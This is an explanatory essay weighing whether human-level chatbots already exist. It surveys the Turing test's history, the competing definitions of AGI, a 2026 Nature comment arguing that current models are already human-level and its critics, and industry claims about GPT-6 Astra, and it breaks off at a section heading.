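# Do Human-Level Chatbots Already Exist, or Are They a Few Years Away?

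## What a human-level chatbot would be, and how the question arose

A human-level chatbot is a program that matches people in conversation. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters disagree about whether one exists yet, and much of the disagreement comes from how they define "matches". On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed it had reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad ability at or above human level). On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, the median forecast for even a "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027, meaning that forecasters thought it equally likely to arrive before or after that date. That forecast dates from some time between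 July and October 2026, so it may predate Astra.

At the same briefing, Brockman acknowledged that the term was imprecise, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) covers more than a dozen proposed tests and frameworks, and none of them is generally accepted.

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person, by text or by voice. The word refers to the whole product, however it works. In the 1960s, chatbots followed lists of hand-written rules. Today they nearly always use a large language model, along with whatever the company adds to it, such as standing instructions, a memory of earlier chats, web search, and perhaps the ability to operate other software.

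A large language model is a system trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. In the first stage, the system predicts each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of writing, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that this task demands considerable knowledge of the world. For example, grammar alone isn't enough to reliably guess how "she put the kettle on because" continues; it also takes some knowledge of kettles. In the second stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. When someone then chats with it, the model receives the conversation so far as text and extends it one fragment at a time. Because the instructions are also text, a few sentences can make the same model write like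 a sulky teenager instead of a polite assistant. Such an instruction is called a persona prompt, and it greatly affects whether people take a chatbot for human.

### Four things "human-level" can mean

The standard that sounds lowest is that people cannot tell the chatbot from a person in conversation. In a typical test, a judge makes small talk by text for five minutes with the chatbot and a real human at the same time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 met this standard when given a persona prompt, with judges picking it as the human 73% of the time.

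Matching a typical adult is a bar about ability, and it makes no difference whether the chatbot hides what it is. The mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission exam, is a fair example of a task. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, gives it as one of the things Metaculus expects of its weak form of general AI, which should do whatever a typical college graduate does easily. (A college graduate is already somewhat above the typical adult, which shows how loosely people set this bar.)

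Another standard is matching experts, people who have spent years on a subject. According to Fried, Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Most adults could not understand the statement of such a result, let alone improve it.

The last bar is doing a remote worker's job, meaning everything an employer could ask of someone who works entirely through a computer. OpenAI says Astra can do one such task, filling in a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer reports wages. But a job involves many tasks in sequence, with interruptions, unclear requests and mistakes that cost money. On the day of the release, Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do such work without critical errors. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an early version of this bar in 2005, an "employment test" in which machines would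 have to do the jobs that people are paid for.

The four bars are not ordered from easiest to hardest. Expert knowledge can make a chatbot fail the first bar, because a stranger who can answer anything does not seem like a person. Jones and Bergen found that judges were right unusually often when they based their verdict on one of the two not knowing something "that any AI should know". A chatbot can also pass for human by seeming less able than an ordinary adult, as chatbots have long done. So "human-level" is close to meaningless unless the bar is named, and two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether a chatbot is human-level.

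### Breadth and level

This confusion rests on another, between how many kinds of thing a system can do and how well it does them. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the distinction into a grid in November 2023, in a paper called "Levels of AGI". One axis is breadth, with just two values: a system is narrow if it handles a defined task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other axis is performance compared with people. Leaving out the bottom row, for things with no AI in them, the grid looked like this:

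| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
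| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The right-hand column is three years old and doesn't cover the models of 2026, but the structure is less dated. Someone who thinks AGI is mainly a matter of breadth can say that it came with the first general-purpose language models, while someone who also requires a high level will put it later, possibly much later, and neither has made a factual mistake.

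The percentiles refer to "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. For writing English, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in it, not with the whole population. Matching a typical adult is therefore a somewhat lower bar than "Competent" for any skill that most people lack. The grid does not include passing for human, because that measures resemblance rather than performance.

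### Turing's game and his forecast

The question nevertheless began with resemblance. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", in which he set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague to discuss and replaced it with one based on a party game. In the original game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer written questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

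Later researchers simplified this into what is now called the Turing test. In the three-party version, which Jones and Bergen treat as Turing's original formulation, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time. Both claim to be the human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which one is. Turing meant the test to be broad. The interrogator may raise almost any subject, so a machine that bluffs about one will have trouble with the next.

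Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Turing meant this as a forecast, not a pass mark, although 30% was later treated as one. On BBC radio in 1952, he said he expected it to take a hundred years or more for a machine to hold its own with no limits on the questions.

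### Earlier claims, from ELIZA to ChatGPT

The systems described below are historical and don't show what chatbots can do in December 2026, but the arguments about them are much less outdated.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and used a rule attached to it to rearrange the sentence into a reply. It also swapped pronouns, so "My boyfriend made me come here" became "Your boyfriend made you come here". If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, which was a good choice because a therapist can answer a question with a question and need not know anything about the world. He had not set out to fool anyone, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in the program. Researchers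 still call the habit of reading human qualities into simple software the ELIZA effect.

ELIZA still fools some people. Jones and Bergen included a version of it in their 2025 experiment to check that judges were paying attention, and the judges took it for the human in 23% of games. Among participants from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, the figure was 27%, three points below Turing's 30%, even though ELIZA understands nothing.

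The American businessman Hugh Loebner funded the first regular contest, the Loebner Prize, which began in Boston in 1991. He offered a large prize for a program that judges could not tell from a person and a small one each year for the most human-like entry. The contest ran until 2019, and nobody ever won the large prize. In the first year, each conversation kept to a single topic. Three judges decided that a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a machine, one of them reasoning that no human would know that much about him. Critics complained for years that the format rewarded tricks rather than progress, since entrants did well with jokes, changes of subject and fake typing errors.

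The most famous dodge came in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers had set the bar at 30%. Knibbs, in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, gathered objections at the time, the sharpest from Joseph Bonneau, a technology researcher at Princeton. Bonneau pointed out that the 30% was Turing's guess about the year 2000 and that a proper bar would be 50%. Goostman also claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges an excuse for gaps in his knowledge and odd sentences. Bonneau added that, by the same method, a program could pass by posing as someone who speaks only Bengali to judges who speak only English. He wanted the program to pose as a literate adult with no language barrier.

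The futurist Ray Kurzweil had bet $20,000 in 2002 that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules of his bet, which Knibbs describes as far stricter, required eight hours of conversation in total and a machine that could convince two of three judges. Kurzweil tried Goostman and did not claim to have won. When he asked how many marbles were in a bowl that had held two before he added two more, the program replied that it had forgotten the exact number.

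In January 2020 Google tried measuring conversational ability without any deception. Its researchers had trained a chatbot called Meena on some 40 billion words, mostly from public social media conversations, and they devised a score called the sensibleness and specificity average. Crowd workers marked whether each reply in a conversation made sense and whether it was specific to what had come before. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit any other statement just as well. The score is the average of the percentage of replies marked sensible and the percentage marked specific. Meena scored 79%, people 86%, and Mitsuku, which had won the Loebner contest's annual prize five times, 56%.

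Meena scored seven points below people, which was near parity on this measure, but the measure was narrow. Raters judged whether replies were sensible and specific, so a false reply could still score well. They did not check whether the chatbot could solve problems or be useful. Meena came close to human level in this one narrow sense years before people considered using chatbots for practical work such as tax returns.

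Google's next conversational model, LaMDA, set off a different argument. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it, told *The Washington Post* that he believed it was sentient. Google replied that the evidence did not support him, put him on leave and dismissed him the following month. Most researchers sided with Google. Whether a chatbot has an inner life is a separate question from whether it matches people at anything, but public discussion has confused the two ever since. Lemoine's case also showed that fluent talk could persuade someone that a chatbot was sentient even when he knew it was a machine, a situation that Turing's game does not cover.

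OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with an account, and a million people signed up within five days. They mostly asked it to write code, explain contracts and draft essays, and judged it by the results rather than trying to find out whether it was human. That moved the dispute away from the first bar and towards the other three, where it has mostly stayed.

Three positions have emerged. On the already-here view, human-level chatbots exist now, and those who deny it keep changing the standard. On the few-years view, today's systems still lack some things that people have, but continued progress will supply them within a few years. On the not-soon view, current methods will not produce a human-level chatbot soon, however well the resulting systems do on tests.

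## The view that human-level chatbots already exist

The view that human-level chatbots already exist is older than the models people now cite as evidence for it. In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Norvig had been its director of research.

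Their argument rested on the breadth of what large language models can do. Earlier AI programs such as MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections, and Deep Blue, which played chess, each had one job. Even programs with several jobs could do only the ones their engineers had prepared them for. A large language model will attempt a task that nobody prepared it for, because the user can describe the task to it. One of their examples was asking a model for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". They also cited the range of topics, tasks, languages and media that the models could handle, but they gave special weight to this ability to attempt new tasks, which they thought marked a real break with earlier AI.

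On this account, later improvements raise the level of an intelligence that is already general. Similarly, ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was already a general-purpose computer. Norvig also compared AGI to powered flight, which arrived at Kitty Hawk in 1903, before most advances in aviation. In a post that Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* reproduces, he wrote that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived". The novelist Robin Sloan made much the same case in January 2026, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. Sloan argued that researchers had trained every earlier landmark system, up to AlphaGo and AlphaFold, for a particular purpose, whereas language models turned out to be good for nearly anything.

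The argument proves less than the essay's title claims, because a reader in 2023 could accept every premise and still deny that any chatbot matched a typical adult. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that the models performed "competently" at almost any information task that people can do, provided someone could put it into words and score the answer. They also admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. A month later, *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), the Google DeepMind paper that set out the grid of levels, mentioned the essay and put ChatGPT and its rivals in the "Emerging" row, about level with an unskilled person. The essay and the paper described roughly the same abilities, but they differed over whether to call a system "AGI" when it could attempt a wide range of tasks but did not yet perform them at a comparably high level.

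Critics were harsher about the essay. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) called it "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of large language models, placed the essay in a tradition of breathless predictions going back to the 1960s.

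### The argument in *Nature*

In early February 2026, *Nature* published a bolder claim, about level as well as breadth. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four authors work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Their article is an invited Comment, which is an opinion piece, not a research paper.

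They begin by assuming that people have general intelligence. The usual informal definition is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, which they refine to having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains rather than engaging with them superficially. They concede that any exact threshold for "enough" would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases instead, counting people as generally intelligent and a pocket calculator as not.

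They then remove four requirements that they think people wrongly add. Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, sets them out:

- Perfection. Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism.
- Universality. Nobody can do every cognitive task, and an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which no human can match.
- Human likeness. The human brain is one design for a thinking system, and there may be others.
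- Superintelligence. General intelligence need not exceed what people can do.

With those gone, the authors sort the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last.

| Tier | What it takes | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
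| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people manage it |

For the lowest tier there was Jones and Bergen's experiment with GPT-4.5.

The last step is what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. We conclude that other people are intelligent, without looking inside their heads, because that best explains what they say, how they solve problems and how they behave. Chen and colleagues say that no single test settles the matter for a person or a machine, but that evidence accumulates, and that there is now more of it for models than we ask of each other. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

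This claim covers two of the four bars, passing for human and matching a typical adult, and part of a third, matching experts. It does not cover the fourth, doing a remote worker's job. The paper criticizes industry leaders for confusing intelligence with profitability and so demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of an individual person.

### Five objections, and how the replies hold up

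The article answers ten objections. Five of them bear most on chatbots.

Critics call chatbots "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding any of it. This objection is testable, because such a system ought to fail on genuinely new problems. In February 2026 the evidence was mixed. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, under the post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), quoted a paper on AI solutions to open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, the right expert could easily have solved any of these problems, and several supposedly new solutions were already in the literature.

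Stronger evidence against the objection came in September, when OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society described it on 10 September. If it holds, critics can still call it a recombination of known techniques, but recombination would then have been enough to solve a problem that had defeated the experts. The internal model was also more capable than Astra, so the result is indirect evidence about the chatbots people use.

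A related complaint is that models have no internal picture of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that a world model requires only the ability to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether an egg would break if it fell on sand instead of stone. Ali Hasan, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written answers look like a native speaker's, even though he understands none of them. Hasan is right that Chen and colleagues assume what Searle denied, that good answers are all there is to understanding. But Searle accepted that the man's answers are good, so the man already meets the standard if the question is whether a chatbot matches people in conversation.

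A weaker reply is that hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods confidently, is becoming less common and that people also have false memories and biases. Elisa Freschi objected at Daily Nous that models make completely different types of mistakes from humans. Another commenter there added that a philosophy professor can say roughly where an answer might be unreliable, while a model's errors come without warning.

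*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment that supports them. People and language models rated the reliability of the same news sources under the same conditions, and their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models kept giving confident ratings even when the input flagged the uncertainty. That work dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Still, the complaint is about recognizing when one might be mistaken, so pointing out that humans make mistakes doesn't answer it.

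Chen and colleagues argue that requiring an intelligent system to have a body reflects a bias towards humans. They point out that people would consider an alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Will Conner replied that Hawking was an embodied person with purposes of his own, and that the serious version of the objection concerns learning from feedback, for which the particular body hardly matters. Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues start by defining general intelligence in terms of what humans can do, which includes controlling a body, so they can hardly dismiss the body as a human bias. They could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as the DeepMind grid does. Their claim would then be narrower but could still apply to chatbots.

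A harder objection is that present models lack agency. They do not set their own goals, and even coding agents typically start work when a user gives them a task. The paper accepts this and compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner said that a student who submitted this answer would have to expand it. A commenter on Leiter Reports developed the objection, arguing that general intelligence includes working out what is worth doing, because nobody specifies the task in an open-ended situation. If the user always does this, the commenter argued, the generality belongs to the user. Another commenter replied that this is more a product choice than a limit of the technology, since companies want predictable models, and that researchers have already investigated agents that develop their own goals.

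How much agency matters depends on the bar. A chatbot can match an expert's answers even if it only responds when asked. But an employee who never noticed that something needed doing would not keep the job for long, so the comparison with the oracle does not show that chatbots meet the remote-worker bar, a claim Chen and colleagues were not defending.

### Replies to the *Nature* article

*Nature* printed at least two replies. One was by Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour, and Marcus. The longer version quoted above was online by 18 February, when New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) discussed it. The three mainly argue that Chen and colleagues mistake benchmark scores for generality. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers can train a model on those tasks or close copies, so that its score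 rises faster than its ability. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a paper from July, similarly argues that available benchmarks do not cover everything that general intelligence demands, so better scores do not prove that a model has it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is much weaker support, because productivity depends on cost, habit and how firms organise their work as well as on what the software can do.

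Their better argument comes from psychology. In a 1964 experiment, researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds then sorted pictures they had never seen. The three authors say this does not show abstract or flexible reasoning beyond the task. Very different processes can produce similar behaviour, and they may produce different behaviour as soon as conditions change.

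Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar point themselves. When a person passes a law exam, they wrote, we assume the person has a range of related abilities, but developers may have tuned a model narrowly to the exam's types of question. The same result is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's abilities, so it is reasonable to demand more evidence from machines. This somewhat weakens the complaint in *Nature* that critics demand more from machines than from people.

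Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacked the inference more directly. An enormous look-up table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation would talk perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. So intelligence cannot consist in behaviour, and how a thing came to behave as it does is relevant evidence. Maudlin compared this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making convincing fakes.

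This objection works against anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour. It is weaker against an argument that treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because such a table would be larger than the visible universe and so no real chatbot could be one. Maudlin answers that language models have now shown that an unintelligent system of practical size can produce generally good outputs. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

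Vannacci (2026), who wrote the other letter, in *AI and the human mind*, denies that people and models are comparable. On this view, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but we do have one for language models, since engineers built them to predict text and know the principle they run on. Vannacci says AGI remains possible, but that showing it would take behaviour the known mechanism cannot fully account for. No computer program could ever meet this condition, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. Vannacci also overstates how much anyone knows about these models. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it manages to predict the next line of a correct proof. Agüera y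 Arcas goes further in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, where, according to the Poggio Lab at MIT, he argues that intelligence is prediction. If he is right, explaining a model's behaviour as prediction doesn't rule out that the model is intelligent.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat thoughtful-looking text as evidence of thought, because engineers optimise models to produce such text. This is a good reason to distrust charm and fluency, but it has less force where work can be judged by something other than a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't.

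Other philosophers thought the question itself was a poor one. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so that the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. Kenny Easwaran said that some artificial systems are by now too different from people for either to count as the more general. Cameron Buckner agreed that we will share the world with agents that exceed us in some ways and fall well short in others. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who runs the blog of that name, gave an example of falling short. Models decide legal cases more like students than like judges, he wrote, because judges often leave their real reasons out of the written opinions from which models learn. (Someone replied that this was ignorance, not a lack of intelligence.)

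The article had supporters too. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, also on Leiter Reports, thought that its conclusion had been true for more than two years, and Martin Peterson found the piece "pretty good and convincing". Duraisamy (2026) agreed but preferred to call it "jagged" or "operational" general intelligence. Chen and colleagues do not seem to have answered their critics in print. In June 2026 the view was still unusual among researchers, at least according to *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026), which itself argues that large language models lack an essential kind of memory.

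### Brockman and Huang in September 2026

Company leaders then repeated the claim without giving the argument for it. At the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Siegler reports. He was more definite in an interview about the model, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, and Brockman left users to decide for themselves.

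On 6 September, three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and pointed out that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia chips were on the way, according to the Free Press Journal. Nvidia makes its money selling those chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts his post with the call by OpenAI's chief scientist, on the same day, for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

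Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition of AGI, a test for it or a threshold, as the AGI Society observed. Brockman did point to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but the foundation that runs it said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", ACS reported. Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", and it is hard to disagree. Chen and colleagues say what would count as general intelligence, so their critics could find specific faults. The two executives are well informed, but they have a great deal of money at stake and offered opinions that can't be checked.

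### Who keeps moving the standard?

People who think human-level chatbots already exist often say that sceptics change the standard each time a machine meets it. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested that critics who had found a new failure might "hold off for a few weeks" before dismissing AI as hype, since newer models kept succeeding where earlier ones had failed.

The charge fits when someone treats a task as a sign of intelligence and drops it only because a machine has done it. Chess is the usual example. Researchers long treated chess as a model problem for studying intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, chess became an example of narrow calculation. A computer-vision engineer commenting on Leiter Reports admitted that language models had already done things he would once have assumed required human intelligence.

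The Turing test is only partly a case of moving the goalposts. Many people did treat it as the goal and lost interest once chatbots began to pass. But Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980, and critics were complaining that the test rewarded tricks while the Loebner Prize was still running. People who never accepted the test aren't moving the goalposts by rejecting it now. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves wrote that if passing a test turns out not to be sufficient, "the test should be amended". Proposing a new test therefore doesn't prove bad faith. Whether the change is fair depends on whether anyone has shown what was wrong with the old test.

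*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research and advisory firm Forrester, makes the accusation against Marcus by name. It says he helped develop a published definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. But Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, so Marcus did not invent them in response to Astra. They had also agreed that completing eight of the ten would count as strong evidence of generality. Marcus had endorsed two standards and chose the harder one when it suited him, which deserves some criticism, but milder criticism than Forrester's.

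Sceptics make the opposite charge, that companies lower the standard until their products meet it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that people have since redefined it as good benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work, often as commercial incentives grew. Huang is the clearest example. TechSpot (2026) pointed out that his September declaration was his second of 2026. When he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, his standard was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. According to R&D World, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Eugene Goostman is another example, although a university, not a company, turned Turing's forecast of 30% into a pass mark. Brockman's remarks fit the charge less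 well because he named no standard.

Defining AGI by paid work doesn't fit the charge either. Doing most of what employers pay for is harder than chatting or passing exams, and Chen and colleagues object that industry's commercial standards are too high. The original standard is also in some doubt. Quattrociocchi and colleagues trace it to a 2007 definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores a system by its average success over a vast range of problems, with some weighted more heavily than others. Easwaran pointed out that the result depends on the weights, and that unless one set of weights is objectively correct, it is doubtful that anything, including a person, could be universally intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense.

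## The view that they are a few years away

Shane Legg, one of the two researchers behind that 2007 definition and now Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in mid-September 2026 that it was premature to say AGI had arrived. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports the remark along with an essay by the institute's directors: Legg; Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chair; and James Manyika, who heads research at Google. The directors concede that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but write that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

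People who hold the few-years view mostly agree with the already-here side about what chatbots can do, but they think the remaining failures matter too much to ignore. Unlike the not-soon side, they expect something close to present methods to fix those failures, though even they are unsure how close. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation published by Hassabis and Manyika (2026), Hassabis calls it an open question whether bigger models will be enough. He would not be surprised if AGI still needed a few breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but he has no doubt that such models will be its backbone.

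### What chatbots still lack

The most commonly cited gap is learning after training. A language model's internal numbers normally stop changing when its developers finish training it. During a conversation, the model can use whatever the user has typed, so it can pick up a house style or the rules of an invented game within minutes, but the model itself is unchanged when the conversation ends. Companies get around this by saving notes about a user and feeding them into later chats, which works better for facts than for skills. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model generally intelligent but said it lacked something important because it did not keep learning from what it encountered in use.

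Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", that language models are less useful than human employees because they don't learn on the job. He had spent many hours trying to get models to do small tasks for his show, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results about five out of ten. A new human assistant might start no better, but would learn what Patel liked, work out why something had failed and get quicker with practice. Patel thinks this ability to learn, more than raw intelligence, is what makes people worth employing. With a model, the employer can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next beginner written notes on what went wrong. He argues that nobody would learn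 to play this way, however good the notes became.

If Patel is right, a model could answer every question as well as a colleague and still be unable to replace one. His argument concerns the remote-worker bar, and it does little to weaken the claim that chatbots match a typical adult in conversation, which does not require months of learning on the job. Patel nevertheless put even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expects dramatic effects when that happens, because copies of one model could each learn a different job and then pool what they had learned.

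When Patel interviewed him in February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, replied that broad training and a very long conversation might get chatbots most of the way to human level without any lasting learning, and that researchers might well solve lasting learning within a year or two anyway. A model that can take in a million fragments of text has room for roughly 750,000 words, or about fifty hours of reading at an ordinary pace. That is enough for a decent introduction to a job, but it is much less than an employee absorbs in a year, and unlike the employee, the model has to reread it for each new conversation.

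Long-term memory is a related gap, and some evidence suggests that better engineering can narrow it. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same both times, so losing its earlier reasoning probably explains much of the lower score. Still, keeping track of a puzzle is far less demanding than remembering a client for three years.

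Hassabis also complains that current systems are unreliable. He says a system can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems and then get elementary mathematics wrong when a question is worded slightly differently, which a human mathematician would not do. He also said that an average person could easily find things language models can't do, such as playing chess to amateur standard or learning a new game. Learning a new game is now a weaker example, because Astra had to work out the ARC-AGI-3 environments without written instructions and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, asked how robust that ability was and called this "THE key question". He suspected that Astra would do best where answers can be checked and would have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus belongs to the not-soon camp, but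 he and Hassabis agree on what needs to be measured.

Small error rates matter because jobs often involve many steps. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a chatbot gets each one right 99% of the time, and nobody catches the errors. It will finish the job without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. A chatbot that seems almost perfect in conversation can therefore do long jobs poorly. People who think human-level chatbots are a few years away find it encouraging that a modest gain in reliability can make such a chatbot good at these jobs quite suddenly.

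Reliability also largely determines whether a chatbot can work without close direction. In May, Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that the coming year of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of just answering, would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. Agents already work alone for long stretches on some tasks, but they are weaker at deciding what the task should be. Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the organisation behind ARC-AGI, makes this distinction. Astra can make sense of a strange environment and pursue goals inside it, but there is no evidence yet that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes of its own.

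That last ability is close to what Hassabis means by creativity, which he regards as the hardest item on the list. He thinks the hardest part of science is asking the right question, so solving a difficult problem doesn't count. By that standard, even the Navier–Stokes proof from OpenAI's internal model falls short, because people had posed the problem. Hassabis wants a system that could propose something like the Riemann hypothesis or invent a game as elegant as Go. His best-known test is to train a model only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said the models of early 2026 would clearly fail this test.

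In September 2026, two researchers who had worked on AGI long before companies took up the term described what they thought was missing. Ben Goertzel, of the SingularityNET Foundation, told Musser that Astra sped up his work but did nothing he couldn't have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objected to how much data and computing power the models use. A truly intelligent system, he said, would not have to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. He said it would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better.

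### Does the list ask too much?

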